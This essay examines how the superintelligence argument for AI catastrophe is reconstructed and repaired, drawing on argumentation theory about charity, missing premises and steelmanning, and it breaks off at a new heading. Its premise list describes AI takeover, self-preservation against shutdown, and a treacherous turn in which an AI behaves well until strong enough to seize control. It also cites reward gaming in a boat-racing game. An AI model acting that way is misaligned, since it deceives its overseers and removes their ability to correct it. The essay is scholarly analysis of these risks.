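# Rebuilding AI Risk Arguments: Charitable Reconstruction and Motivated Repair

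## The argument from superintelligence and the ways of rebuilding it

The argument from superintelligence concludes that an artificial intelligence (AI) far smarter than people would probably wipe them out or take permanent control of their future, unless its makers had first solved some hard problems. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its best-known form in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). Much of it goes back to essays by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2000 founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Critics have since attacked nearly every step of the argument, and its defenders have restated it more than once, partly because engineers now build AI differently from the way Bostrom's examples suggest.

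All this restating makes the argument hard to assess, as a 2025 dispute shows. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, had just published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a popular book that argues for the claim in its title. Clara Collier objected in *More Was Possible*, a review for the magazine Asterisk, that this claim depends on a fast takeoff, a quick, sharp climb from subhuman to superhuman ability, and that the book gives almost no reason to expect one. Yudkowsky answered that his arguments do not depend on fast takeoff. Max Harms argued the same at length in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. He granted that MIRI had talked since its early days about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster, but held that the core of the argument does not depend on one.

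There is evidence both that this reply corrects a misreading and that it rescues a conclusion that has lost its support. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, an early summary of the organisation's case by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, gave its aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe "resulting from an intelligence explosion", which makes the explosion look like a premise. But in 2016 Yudkowsky listed four statements for the economist Bryan Caplan to accept or deny, and the third, as Caplan (2016) reprinted it, required only rapid gains in capability, large differences in capability, or some mixture of the two, so a slow rise that ended far above the human level would satisfy it.

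Collier also narrowed the objection during the exchange, admitting in reply to Harms that the first wording, about an intelligence explosion, had been too extreme. Collier still held that the book's argument needs some radical discontinuity between the first dangerous system and the systems before it, because its conclusion is that everyone *will* die. Without that discontinuity, Collier thought the case "maybe plausible" but not certain. So part of the disagreement was about how strong a conclusion the premise had to support.

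### The classic argument in six premises

Disputes of this kind are easy to start because the argument has no official list of premises. Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, remarked that authors rarely, if ever, lay out its structure, and that even the book-length defences do not. One version, close to Bostrom's own terms, runs like this:

1. People can build a superintelligence, an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually every domain that matters, and they probably will if research continues.
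2. AI capability will jump suddenly in one system instead of rising gradually across many (the discontinuity assumption). That system will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to take over the world.
3. Almost any level of intelligence can in principle go with almost any final goal (the orthogonality thesis), so high intelligence does not by itself bring goodwill towards people.
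4. Nobody knows how to produce an explicit function that ranks outcomes as people would (the value specification problem), and simple, inhuman goals are easier to build in. The first superintelligence will therefore probably have a final goal that people would reject.
5. Agents with very different final goals would pursue similar means, such as resources and self-preservation (instrumental convergence). People use resources and can switch machines off, so they would be in the way.
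6. A misaligned system, one whose goals conflict with what its makers want, would behave well while weak and turn on people once it was strong enough (the treacherous turn). Good behaviour in tests is therefore poor evidence of safety.

The conclusion is that the default outcome of building a superintelligence is existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparably permanent loss.

The orthogonality thesis establishes less than its reputation suggests, because it is only a claim about which minds are possible. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. A system could have any amount of that skill and use it to count the grains of sand on a beach, calculate the decimals of pi or make paperclips. The thesis does not establish how likely people are to build such a system, and Bostrom added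 in a footnote that it does not imply that giving a system any particular goal would be easy in practice. The likelihood has to come from premise 4, for which the paper offers only the remark that a pi-calculating superintelligence is "probably technically easier" to build than one that values human welfare.

Instrumental convergence rests on the observation that an agent is more likely to get what it wants, for a wide range of wants, if it still exists next year, still has its present goal, and has better technology and more matter and energy. This may apply even to modest goals. Bostrom imagined an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could go on acquiring resources to keep rechecking the count, as long as it had nothing better to do. The reasoning is clearest for an agent with no serious rivals. Bostrom conceded that when several agents have similar power, strategic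 considerations complicate matters in ways that nobody yet fully understands. Premise 5 therefore depends partly on premise 2, and a defender who gives up the sudden jump also needs to strengthen the case for premise 5.

The treacherous turn is a response to the objection that developers would notice trouble in time. *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt from Bostrom's 2014 book, describes an AI whose final goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can do this only by being helpful, charming and profitable, and it grows more so as its abilities improve. Then it becomes intelligent enough to see that putting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would work better. It goes ahead if it is already too strong to stop, and otherwise may hide the idea until it is. Up to that point, the safety record would have improved with every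 gain in intelligence.

Others have divided the argument differently. The philosopher John Danaher, on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2014), found three prongs in Bostrom's case for doom, whereas Quillette (2024) gave a longer outline with a rapid intelligence explosion as a separate step. The conclusions also differ. In Quillette's outline, doom is the very likely default. In *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence": The Central Argument*, a reconstruction on a German university's website, catastrophe is "a plausible default outcome" of an intelligence explosion. Vold and Harris conclude only that it is *possible* to build AI systems that pose an existential threat, a conclusion that needs less support. One of their four premises is that AI systems are likely to adopt intermediate goals that harm human interests, but they have no premise that a final goal people would reject is likely.

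### From written goals to trained behaviour

Many of the early examples suggest a machine whose goal somebody typed in. The 2012 paper refers to a goal "set by the programmers", and the sponsor's AI goes wrong because it follows the literal wording of its instruction. Engineers now build the leading systems through deep learning. They start with an artificial neural network, a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values, and use a training procedure to adjust those values until the outputs score well. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, describe one central technique, reinforcement learning: the system attempts a task, a reward signal grades the attempt, and the procedure changes the system so that it will do better next time. The designer specifies the behaviour only indirectly, by choosing the reward. Premise 4 then divides into two problems.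 Outer alignment concerns whether the training objective matches what people want. It failed in one boat-racing video game, where designers rewarded points and the system steered in circles collecting them instead of winning the race. Inner alignment concerns whether the trained system adopts the objective. Another system learned to pick up shields as a defence against monsters, and kept picking them up in places that had no monsters. It is disputed whether this shift helps or hurts the classic argument. Yudkowsky and Soares take the fact that AIs are "grown, not crafted" as a reason to expect alien values, while Collier points out that they are grown on human writing. The idea is also not entirely new, since Yudkowsky (2006) had already imagined researchers arriving at AI by accumulating algorithms that worked, without deeply understanding the whole.

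### Reporting an argument, improving it and testing its conclusion

People who work on an argument like this one may want to report what its author argued, improve it, or find out whether its conclusion is true. A report has to match what the author wrote. An improvement has to make the conclusion follow from the existing premises or from more believable ones, and it can succeed even if the author would have rejected it. Finding out whether the conclusion is true requires looking at the world, and any one argument is only part of the evidence.

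Caplan did all of these within a few lines, which shows how easily they can be mixed together. Yudkowsky's first statement included the point that AIs are not automatically nice. Caplan agreed, but called this a flimsy reason to worry, because no creature is automatically nice. Caplan wrote that for the conclusion to follow, the statement should become "AIs have a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice." Caplan presented this change as an improvement, and it is one. Caplan then judged the new premise plausible, but only because governments would build un-nice AIs on purpose, and thought that no scarier than the un-nice governments that already exist. A reader who remembers only that judgment could wrongly conclude that Yudkowsky's argument was about malicious governments.

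A commenter on the post pointed out that Caplan had already accepted instrumental convergence, which seems to imply that people could make dangerous AIs by accident. If so, Yudkowsky's list already implied something close to the new premise, and Caplan made it explicit rather than adding it.

A faithful reconstruction, unlike a repair, contains only what the author said, accepted or was logically committed to. It can include an unstated premise that the argument needs for its conclusion to follow, provided the author was committed to it. Danaher set a good example in an earlier post on Philosophical Disquisitions (2012), which credited Bostrom with two explicit theses, found another implicit in the discussion, and labelled it "my own interpolation into the text". Quillette's outline spoils its report with a small mistake, explaining "orthogonal to" human goals as "at variance with" them.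 Bostrom meant that goals and intelligence vary independently, so a superintelligence could have excellent values. On Quillette's reading, the thesis is already about conflict with humanity, and a reader would hardly notice that premise 4 still needs an argument.

Repair means changing or adding premises so that an argument works better, whether or not its author held them. There is nothing dishonest about this. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, openly defends a narrower orthogonality thesis than Bostrom's. Bales and colleagues go further and restate the classic argument to fit systems trained by deep learning. In their account, a single overwhelming intelligence is just one way for AI to gain dangerous power. Software is easy to copy, so large numbers of merely capable systems might gain that power by working together, or people might gradually hand it over because the systems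 are useful. Premise 2 is no longer essential, and a person could accept the reasons for its replacements (easy copying, commercial and military usefulness) without holding any view about catastrophe.

Motivated repair lacks reasons of that sort. It adds premises because they save the conclusion. Yudkowsky described the pattern in 2006, as a warning about careless thinking about alien minds. Old science-fiction magazines often showed a bug-eyed monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. Suppose someone asks the illustrator why a giant insect would not prefer other giant insects. The illustrator replies that the monster, after meeting some human women, would see that soft skin is nicer and re-engineer itself to like it. Only someone who already had the picture to defend would believe this about insects. Yudkowsky called this rationalization, which means starting from the conclusion and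 searching for "a neutral-seeming line of reasoning leading there". The same test applies to Yudkowsky's own side and to the critics. A premise can fail the test and still be true, because the test concerns only why someone chose it.

Steelmanning and the Ideological Turing Test (ITT) are two further practices for dealing with opponents' views. Steelmanning means addressing a stronger version of an argument than the one its author gave. The ITT, which Caplan named, checks whether someone can state a view as convincingly as the people who hold it. The two can conflict, because a steelman may use premises that the opponent would reject, which a good performance on the ITT must avoid. Both differ from the older principle of charity, which is a guide to what a speaker meant and favors the interpretation that makes the speaker more reasonable.

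Harms offered a labelled steelman of Collier, in which gradual progress would give researchers practice on weaker AIs, so that they would broadly succeed once failure became catastrophic. Harms also voiced a reply on Yudkowsky's behalf, while admitting uncertainty about what the real Yudkowsky would say. The steelman was a fair attempt, but it misstated Collier's claim by strengthening it, which also made it easier to attack. Collier answered that the claim had only ever been that gradual progress might save everyone, not that it would, and that a book claiming certain death had to rule this out.

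### Refuted arguments and true conclusions

Keeping these activities apart matters most when somebody draws a conclusion about the actual danger, because refuting an argument removes a reason to believe its conclusion without giving a reason to disbelieve it. One commenter under Caplan's post gave each of Yudkowsky's four statements a 50% chance at best, multiplied them, and got about 6% as the chance that world-destroying superintelligence is a problem. Even if the four are independent, the product, 0.5⁴ or 0.0625, is only the chance that *this argument* succeeds. The chance of catastrophe is 0.0625 plus 0.9375 times the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails. If that last chance were 10%, a figure chosen only for illustration, the total would be nearly 16%.

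The mistake is just as easy to make in the other direction. If the argument that people will gradually hand power to useful machines is convincing, it gives us reason to worry, but no reason to think that readers in 2014 were right to expect a sudden jump. Policies based on the old argument don't automatically follow from the new one either. Yudkowsky and Soares want international monitoring of anyone who owns more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024. Collier argues that this proposal depends on there being a single superintelligent AI that no other system can monitor or counter. Harms denies that Yudkowsky and Soares's book assumes this, and quotes its description of a future with thousands of superhuman AIs biding their time together. If Harms is right, the case for monitoring chips also has to hold in a future with many such AIs.

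## How missing premises are supplied, and who must accept them

A faithful reconstruction can include premises that the author never stated, so whoever reconstructs the argument has to work out what they are. Philosophers who study argument have worried about how to do this for decades, mostly using examples unrelated to AI. They call an argument with an unstated premise an enthymeme. People leave a premise out because it is too obvious to state, because it is so controversial that they would rather nobody noticed it, or because they never realised the argument needed it.

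In *The Problem of Missing Premises* (2018), an essay from the 1980s that she later republished, Trudy Govier counts an unstated assumption as a missing premise only if it fills an inference gap, a place where the stated premises do not lead to the conclusion as they should. "Al is older than Bill, Bill is older than Charlie, so Al is older than Charlie" takes for granted that "Al" names the same person throughout, but it has no gap. A critic who wrote down every such assumption would never finish, because each new sentence would bring assumptions of its own. Govier also warns that people too easily add missing premises ad hoc to save an interpretation they already favour.

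### From unknown languages to ordinary arguments

The usual advice for supplying an argument's missing premises is to be charitable, but the principle of charity was first proposed for a different problem. In 1959 Neil Wilson suggested interpreting a speaker's use of a name as referring to the individual that would make the largest number of the speaker's statements true. W. V. Quine applied the idea in 1960 to translating a wholly unfamiliar language. He thought that if a translation has people asserting something startlingly false, the translator is more likely to have made a mistake than the people are to believe something so silly.

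Donald Davidson went further in the 1970s and made charity a precondition of understanding anyone. Katharina Stevens's *Avoiding Toxic Charity in Argumentation* (2025) explains the problem he wanted to solve. An interpreter has to know what a speaker believes to work out what the speaker means, and vice versa. Davidson's solution is to assume that the speaker is right about most things. If someone says the same unfamiliar sentence whenever it rains, an interpreter can guess that it means "it is raining", but only by assuming that the speaker has noticed the rain.

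Quine and Davidson both thought that the same principle applies between speakers of the same language. When a neighbour uses "cool" in a way that sounds absurd, we reinterpret the word instead of concluding that the neighbour has gone mad. In *A New Approach to Charity* (2018), another of the republished essays, Govier accepted that the people we interpret lie on a spectrum, from a speaker of an unknown language, through a microbiologist and a child, to a close friend. But she pointed out that small differences add up, just as a person who gains an ounce a day will eventually be a hundred pounds heavier.

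A reader of a newspaper column already understands nearly all of its words and knows what columns are for, though a term may be ambiguous or an inference may look odd. The translator needs charity because there is hardly any other evidence, but the reader has plenty of evidence, and charity can conflict with it. Stevens also notes that people usually argue because they disagree, so an interpreter can't simply assume that both sides already believe the truth about the disputed point. Marcin Lewiński, in *The Paradox of Charity* (2012), called the principle a "loan-concept" from the philosophy of language, and its role in interpreting arguments is considerably different.

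### How much charity

Paul Thagard and Richard Nisbett, whose work Govier used, distinguished five strengths of charity:

1. Do not assume in advance that people are irrational.
2. Do not give the interpretation that they are irrational any head start over the others.
3. Do not judge them irrational without an account, supported by evidence, of what they are doing when they break the rules of good reasoning.
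4. Judge them irrational only if the evidence is overwhelming.
5. Never judge them irrational.

Govier calls the third level moderate charity and the last two strong charity. Thagard and Nisbett rejected both strong versions. One of their examples was a passage in which Hegel wrote that a moving thing is here and not here at the same moment. Hegel used the German words for "and" and "not" in their familiar senses, and apparently believed that motion really was contradictory, so a translator who removed the contradiction out of charity would not be taking him seriously.

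Govier had three objections to strong charity. It lets an interpreter discount good evidence about what somebody said. It also makes other people sound like the interpreter, who can judge what is plausible only by the interpreter's own standards. And it leaves nobody to correct, because the interpreter turns every bad argument into a good one before criticizing it.

Govier based her case for moderate charity on the philosopher Paul Grice's view that conversation depends on people making the contributions its purpose requires. She reasoned that the purpose of arguing is to exchange reasons with people who may disagree, so a listener should presume that arguers are offering what they take to be good reasons, unless there is evidence against it. This presumption doesn't apply to a twenty-second television advertisement, even at the start. When the wording, the context and the arguer's known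 views support two readings equally well, the listener should choose the more plausible one.

The president of Canada's atomic energy company once said that reactor waste could be safely buried. "Safely" could mean with no risk at all or with a small, acceptable risk, and a moderately charitable reader would choose the second meaning. The same reader would still find a hasty inference in a letter to a newspaper that said Calgary is an unfriendly city because the people at the zoo were unfriendly. The word "because" shows that the writer is drawing a conclusion about the city from the people at the zoo.

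Govier's most useful example for arguments about catastrophe is a Cold War columnist who called it certain that existing nuclear weapons "will not disappear". A very charitable critic would add "in the foreseeable future". Govier thought this addition ignored the columnist's emphasis on certainty and could do harm, since readers might accept the mild claim and then, without noticing, believe the strong one. She thought a critic with a substantial audience should point out the ambiguity instead of resolving it in the columnist's favour, because perhaps 100,000 people were reading the column. The same applies to calling catastrophe the "default outcome" of building a superintelligence, which people can take to mean anything from a serious possibility to a near-certainty.

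Moderate charity leaves much undecided, as Govier admitted. The evidence rarely supports two readings exactly equally, and an interpreter may have to choose between a version with good reasoning from bad premises and one with bad reasoning from good premises.

### Charmides and Lysis

She explored that last choice in *A Dialogic Exercise* (2018), in which two characters, Charmides and Lysis, each write a policy on missing premises and test it on seven real arguments.

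Charmides studies arguments to find out whether their conclusions are true. Charmides always tries to fill any gap in an argument, reasoning that nobody sets out to make an argument with a gap in it. The added premise has to close the gap and be true or at least plausible. It doesn't have to make the argument deductively valid, so that true premises would guarantee the conclusion, because some good arguments only make their conclusions likely. After the repair, the premises always support the conclusion well enough, so any remaining fault must lie in a premise.

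Lysis evaluates how well a particular arguer has supported the conclusion. It often leaves a gap alone, because the arguer may have lower standards and may have meant the inference exactly as it stands. Lysis allows a premise to be added only if there is good reason to think that the arguer accepted it or was logically committed to it by other things they said. The added premise must not contradict the stated premises or the conclusion, or make a stated premise redundant. If no premise qualifies, the argument has failed. Lysis treats the search for better reasons as a separate inquiry.

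Lysis and Charmides differed most over a French professor, François Chatelet, who was defending universities against charges of incompetence. Chatelet admitted having given credits to idiots, said that there were bigger idiots in the government, and asked whether it was up to him to be more rigorous than the electorate. Lysis called this irrelevant, since the standards for politicians have nothing to do with the standards for degrees. Charmides supplied three missing premises: that voters, by tolerating idiots in government, show that the community tolerates idiots; that professors who give credits to idiots are showing the same tolerance; and that professors need not be stricter than voters. These made the argument coherent, but Charmides still rejected it, mainly because the last premise is false, since degrees are supposed to certify special qualifications.

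Charmides and Lysis never disagreed about whether an argument succeeded. Good arguments needed few or no added premises. When a lawyer for a civil liberties group objected that "half of us" would end up in criminal court if coarse language were a crime, both added the premise that this would be undesirable, which was obviously true and which the lawyer obviously believed. Lysis noticed that for bad arguments, Charmides seemed to think of the objection Lysis would have made, add its negation as a premise, and then reject that premise. Lysis conceded that the technique was a powerful way to criticize arguments, because it sometimes exposed problems Lysis would have missed.

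However, this agreement depends a lot on the choice of examples. In the arguments Charmides had to work hardest to repair, the added premises were mostly false or doubtful. If they had been true, Charmides would have called the arguments good, but Lysis would still have said that the arguments as written gave too little support for their conclusions.

Charmides also admitted not using the charitable policy in live debate, where it is easier to ask the other person what they meant. Charmides eventually reserved it for authors who are unavailable and deserve to be taken seriously, a restriction that Lysis called "dialectical elitism". By that standard, supplying premises for Bostrom or Yudkowsky is harder to justify, because both can answer for themselves.

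### Adler's defence, and the debate since

Govier herself sympathizes more with Lysis. The best theoretical support for Charmides comes from Jonathan Adler, who argued in "Why Be Charitable?" (1981) that charity helps us find the truth. Adler relied on Karl Popper's idea that we learn most from severe tests. If an argument fails in its strongest form, the whole line of reasoning is probably flawed, whereas a failure in a weak form may be due only to the wording.

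Govier replied that charity comes in too early for this, because interpreters use it to decide what the premises are. A critic who improves the premises therefore learns whether the conclusion follows from the improved ones, not whether it follows from the ones the arguer gave. She added that a critic who wanted to discover whether the conclusion is true should bring in everything relevant, and would hardly need the arguer's text. Adler returned to the subject in 1995, accepting Govier's use of Grice but still defending charity as a means to knowledge. He argued that even a fairly strong principle of charity would not make fallacies disappear. If he is right, her worry about having nobody left to correct is somewhat weaker. Govier later wrote that she should have taken the epistemic approach more seriously, though she still thought it would support only moderate charity.

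Adler's advice seems right for someone deciding whether to worry about AI, since they have no reason to stop at the first badly worded argument. It becomes misleading only when they report the result as a judgment of what Bostrom or Yudkowsky wrote.

A more recent paper, *Charity Principles in Philosophical Argumentation* (Shields 2025, in the journal Argumentation), divides the charity principles found in textbooks and philosophical writing into maximal and sub-maximal ones, according to how they function as rules for interpreting and reconstructing arguments. Govier's moderate charity would presumably count as sub-maximal. Shields argues that these principles are best understood as pragmatic rules, not merely moral or epistemic ones. That would help explain why attempts to derive a single right amount of charity from fairness alone, or from the search for truth alone, have run into trouble.

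Stevens distinguishes two kinds of charity by whose point of view the interpreter adopts. Egocentric charity looks for a reading that gives what the interpreter considers a strong reason, as Charmides does. Emic charity, named after an approach in anthropology, looks for the reading that explains why the arguer thought the reason was strong. Stevens thinks each goes wrong on its own. The egocentric interpreter may replace the arguer's reason with one the interpreter already had, while the emic interpreter may understand why the arguer believes something without considering whether the arguer's reason is a reason for anyone else. She recommends combining the two, for instance by using emic charity first and egocentric charity afterwards. An interpreter of Yudkowsky would then find out what else he believes about how AI systems acquire goals before asking whether any of it should persuade a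 reader who starts from different assumptions.

Paglieri (2007), in *No More Charity, Please!*, doubts that ordinary listeners are charitable at all. On this account, people fill in each other's arguments to save effort, and they care more about reaching a good argument for their own purposes than about recovering the speaker's. Most readers may well absorb an argument like Bostrom's this way, and if so, they could easily remember premises they supplied themselves.

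### The reiteration problem

It is tempting to say that a reconstruction succeeds once the argument is valid, but validity is much too easy to get. Take any premises P and any conclusion C, and add the premise "if P, then C". The conclusion now follows, whatever P and C happen to be. Dale Jacquette, in *Charity and the Reiteration Problem for Enthymemes* (1996), gives this example:

1. Roses are red.
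2. If roses are red, then violets are blue. (added)
3. Therefore, violets are blue.

Requiring the premises to be true as well does not help. Logicians often use a sense of "if" in which a conditional is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. In that sense the added premise is true, because violets are blue. So the argument is valid and has true premises, but it still gives nobody a reason to think that violets are blue.

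An interpreter who supplies a premise more general than the bare conditional may attribute to the arguer a claim they never made. Govier discusses a passage by Garrett Hardin about limiting population growth. Hardin supposed that it would not be shocking to sterilise a woman at the birth of her twentieth child, and proposed lowering the number until it was small enough to control the population. The bare conditional, "If the first is permissible, so is the second", only repeats his inference. The premise "Whatever is permissible in an extreme case is permissible in a less extreme but socially important one" adds something new, but Hardin may never have believed it, and it is much easier to refute than what he wrote.

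Jacquette argues that we can't ban the bare conditional, which only repeats the inference, because an author sometimes does hold it and leave it unsaid, as we might later learn from a private letter. Jacquette instead ranks the possible additions. Plausible additions that do more than repeat the inference come first, plausible ones that only repeat it come second, and implausible additions of either kind come last. The interpreter works down the list, striking out whatever conflicts with other evidence about the author.

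Jacquette also allows weakening the conclusion, a repair that people tend to overlook. In Alexandre Dumas's novel *The Black Tulip*, a school of tulip-fanciers reasons that to despise flowers is to offend God, that the offence grows with the beauty of the flower, and that the tulip is the most beautiful flower. They conclude that whoever despises the tulip offends God "beyond measure". The premises support only the claim that despising tulips is the worst offence of its kind, so Jacquette prefers that as the conclusion and treats the rest as exaggeration.

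### Asking the arguer, or working out what the arguer believes

To improve arguments online, Cardiff University's *Argument Repair* (2019) recommends the logician Richard Epstein's three conditions for adding a premise. The premise must make the argument valid or strong, be plausible to both the person adding it and the other person, and be more plausible than the conclusion. Epstein's method also assumes that the other person knows the subject, is able and willing to reason well, and is not lying.

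The third condition deals with reiteration. Someone who is sure that roses are red will doubt "if roses are red, then violets are blue" as much as they doubt that violets are blue, so the conditional can't help convince them. But "more plausible" has to refer to how plausible people find a premise before they see what follows from it. Once they are sure of the stated premise and see that the added one makes the conclusion follow, they cannot consistently be more confident in the added premise than in the conclusion.

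Epstein's second condition is a compromise between Charmides, who wants the premise to be plausible, and Lysis, who wants the arguer to accept it. The simplest way to check it is to ask. For an arguer who isn't there to answer, Brun and Rott (2013), in *Interpreting Enthymematic Arguments Using Belief Revision*, propose a procedure that doesn't involve hunting for a missing premise. They think that there is usually no fact about which premise is *the* missing one. An interpreter should instead build up a picture of everything relevant that the author believes, and test the argument against it:

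1. Start with the beliefs that the interpreter would have in the author's situation, and adjust them to fit whatever evidence there is about this particular author.
2. Record whether the author accepts the premises and the conclusion, rejects them, or is only supposing them for the sake of argument.
3. Take the conclusion out of this set of beliefs, along with enough other beliefs that the rest no longer imply it. Then put in the premises, making room for them if necessary, and see whether the conclusion comes back. If B is the author's state of belief, p the premises and c the conclusion, the test is (B ÷ c) ∗ p ⊢ c, where ÷ means taking a belief out, ∗ means putting one in while keeping everything consistent, and ⊢ means "implies".
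4. If the conclusion doesn't come back, look for the smallest change to the picture on which the author believes "if p, then c". If the new picture is close enough to the old one, adopt it and count the argument as valid. Otherwise, conclude that the author reasoned badly.

Taking the conclusion out first matters because authors usually believe their conclusions already. If it stayed in, almost any premise would pass.

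One of their examples is "Sarah's teaching is excellent, therefore she will get tenure", said where everyone knows that tenure requires excellent teaching and research, and nothing else. The interpreter infers that the speaker thinks Sarah's research is excellent. Removing "she will get tenure" from the speaker's beliefs means giving up either the belief about her teaching or the belief about her research. The argument passes if the speaker gives up the belief about teaching, because adding it back as the premise restores the conclusion. It fails if the speaker gives up the belief about research, since the premise doesn't restore that belief. The outcome therefore depends on which belief the speaker holds more firmly.

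The fourth step brings back something like the reiterative conditional, but now the interpreter has to suppose that the author believes it. That is easy when someone says "Socrates was a hoplite, therefore he was a soldier", since the speaker probably believes that if Socrates was a hoplite, he was a soldier. To save "Every Catholic priest is male, so John is a Catholic priest", an interpreter would have to suppose that the author can hardly imagine a world in which all Catholic priests are male and John isn't one of them. It is kinder to say that the author made a mistake. Brun and Rott offer no formula for "close enough" and leave it to the interpreter's judgment. They also accept that the same argument can be valid from one author and invalid from another.

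### An AI argument under both policies

Someone who remembers only the orthogonality thesis from the classic argument might reason that because AI could have almost any goal, advanced AI will probably have a harmful one. This doesn't follow, because showing that an outcome is possible doesn't show that it is probable. For example, a newborn baby could grow up to speak almost any language, but a baby born in Lisbon will probably speak Portuguese.

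Charmides and Lysis would both refuse to add "if AI could have almost any goal, then advanced AI will probably have a harmful one", which only repeats the inference. Charmides might next consider "every possible goal is equally likely, and most of them are harmful". This closes the gap, but the first half is implausible, because developers do not draw goals out of a hat. A better attempt needs three premises:

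- Most of the goals that an AI could have would lead it to harm people.
- Developers have little control over which of these goals an advanced AI ends up with.
- Nothing else about the way people build AI strongly favours harmless goals.

With these premises, the inference is reasonable, though not deductively valid. Instrumental convergence gives some support to the first premise. The third is the easiest to overlook and perhaps the hardest to defend, and Collier's remark about human writing is a reason to doubt it. Charmides would conclude that the reasoning is fine but that the case depends on premises people still dispute. The case also needs all three to be true. Someone who gives each an 80% chance, and treats them as independent, should give all three together only about 51%.

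The premises Lysis would add depend on who makes the argument. If it comes from an anonymous commenter who has written nothing else, Lysis has no grounds for adding any. The verdict is then that the inference is hasty, which implies nothing about how dangerous advanced AI will be.

If Bostrom had offered the argument in 2012, Lysis could use instrumental convergence and the remark that a pi-calculating superintelligence would probably be easier to build than a benevolent one, both from Bostrom's paper of that year. Bostrom's footnote about giving a system a particular goal helps less, because it doesn't go as far as saying that developers would have little control. These additions narrow the gap but don't close it, because people sometimes build the harder system when the easier one is dangerous. If Yudkowsky and Soares had offered the argument in 2025, Lysis could go further, because their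 view that growing an AI tends to give it alien values commits them to something close to the second and third premises. The version that Lysis allows them would then be nearly the same as Charmides's.

Brun and Rott's procedure covers only arguments meant to be deductively valid, but it gives similar results if "probably" is treated as part of the conclusion. An interpreter can reasonably ascribe beliefs about uncontrolled, alien goals to Yudkowsky and Soares. The commenter has given no sign of such beliefs, so the interpreter would have to decide whether the commenter more likely holds them without saying so or confused "could" with "probably will". Under Epstein's conditions, someone should ask the commenter.

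We can also take Jacquette's other option and weaken the conclusion to "Therefore advanced AI *might* have a harmful goal". This needs only the premise that some of the goals an AI could have are harmful, which hardly anyone on either side would deny. Vold and Harris claim about as much when they conclude that dangerous AI is possible. But the weaker conclusion drops the commenter's "probably", which is what most of the dispute is about.

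The two policies lead to different judgments of the commenter if Charmides's three premises turn out to be true. Charmides would say that the commenter had a good argument that only needed filling out. Lysis would say that the commenter reached a true conclusion by a bad inference, and that whoever found the evidence for the premises deserves the credit.

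## Whether critics should strengthen an argument before answering it

The disagreement between Charmides and Lysis also divides people who write about AI risk, some of whom have seen strangers repair their arguments. In 2008 Steven Kaas, who wrote the blog Black Belt Bayesian, advised people who want to produce truth, and not merely be on the right side of a dispute, to fix their opponents' arguments. He compared an opposing argument to a monster and said that to win, you have to fight both the one you meet and "the most horrible thing that can be constructed from its corpse".

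People later called this steelmanning, and by 2017 two prominent writers had objected to having it done to their own arguments. In a comment on a 2016 essay by Ozy Brennan, Yudkowsky wrote that the way to understand and communicate with someone is to pass their Ideological Turing Test. He thought steelmanning usually implied that the other person was as hapless as the media. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, complained that "steel-man" versions of his arguments rarely resembled what he thought.

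### Bensinger and Davis

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, agreed with them. In *ITT-passing and civility are good; "charity" is bad; steelmanning is niche*, Bensinger (2022) described steelmanning as useful for occasions such as brainstorming, but a bad habit in most disagreements. What somebody believes is a question of fact, and sometimes they believe something foolish. A critic who swaps in a better belief makes the mistake harder to notice and the person's behaviour harder to understand. The critic will also tend to choose a belief that they find natural themselves. That can do a lot of damage in a dispute about AI, where people often disagree about background assumptions, because the critic may replace the assumption in dispute.

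Bensinger likes the word "charity" even less, since it can mean finding out what someone really thinks, improving on it, or just being friendly. People can call any criticism uncharitable if it makes their position sound absurd, without having to produce a better version. Bensinger admitted that this vagueness has a social use, because it lets people drop a false view without much embarrassment by saying they meant the more sensible one all along. He still concluded that people should stop using the word, and should treat correcting for their bias against opponents and being civil as separate goals.

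Yudkowsky allowed one kind of steelman. A critic can reject someone's reason for believing X, accept X for a different reason, and ask whether that is enough to move on. It may not be, if the original reason matters later in the argument. For example, Caplan conceded that AI might be dangerously un-nice, but only if governments built it that way. This accepts Yudkowsky's premise but doesn't support the conclusion he wants to draw, since a danger that comes only from malicious governments gives well-meaning developers no reason to stop.

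In *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche*, Davis (2024) takes the opposite view from Bensinger. Davis mostly wants to know about the world, and cares about other people's beliefs only as far as they help with that. Davis couldn't pass an Ideological Turing Test for Islam or extrasensory perception, and sees no urgent need to. Davis also doesn't want critics to have to pass such a test before pointing out a flaw in Davis's own ideas, since that would make criticism harder. If a criticism is faulty but a repaired version would expose a real weakness, Davis learns nothing by rebutting the original.

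Davis compared steelmanning to programming, where people often accept a colleague's suggested change with changes of their own. This is so common that it doesn't have a name. The comparison is less helpful for arguments about superintelligence. A programmer can run the program to see whether it works, but nobody can do that with an argument about machines that don't exist yet, so the critic has to rely on their own sense of what is plausible. Davis conceded that some people who think they are steelmanning make the argument worse, and that asking them to try the Ideological Turing Test first is then a crucial remedy. Harms's steelman of Collier, which turned "might save everyone" into something easier to attack, shows that this can happen even when the critic is careful and labels the result.

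Davis later described the community as having completely reversed its position. In his account, people in 2008 recommended fixing opponents' arguments because doing so produces truth, and in 2017 they condemned it because Yudkowsky and Karnofsky were "on record" against it. This isn't quite fair to Yudkowsky, who gave reasons in the message Davis was quoting from. He wrote that if someone doesn't have a good argument, it is false to pretend that they do, and that people who want to invent better arguments should leave the other person out of it.

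One commenter on Davis's post suggested that steelmanning is best for positions and not for people, which settles most of the dispute. Yudkowsky and Karnofsky objected to critics who claimed to be responding to them but answered arguments they hadn't made, while Davis defended searching for the best argument, whoever thought of it. A critic can do what Davis wants and still meet Karnofsky's objection by saying which parts of the argument the critic added.

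### The iron man

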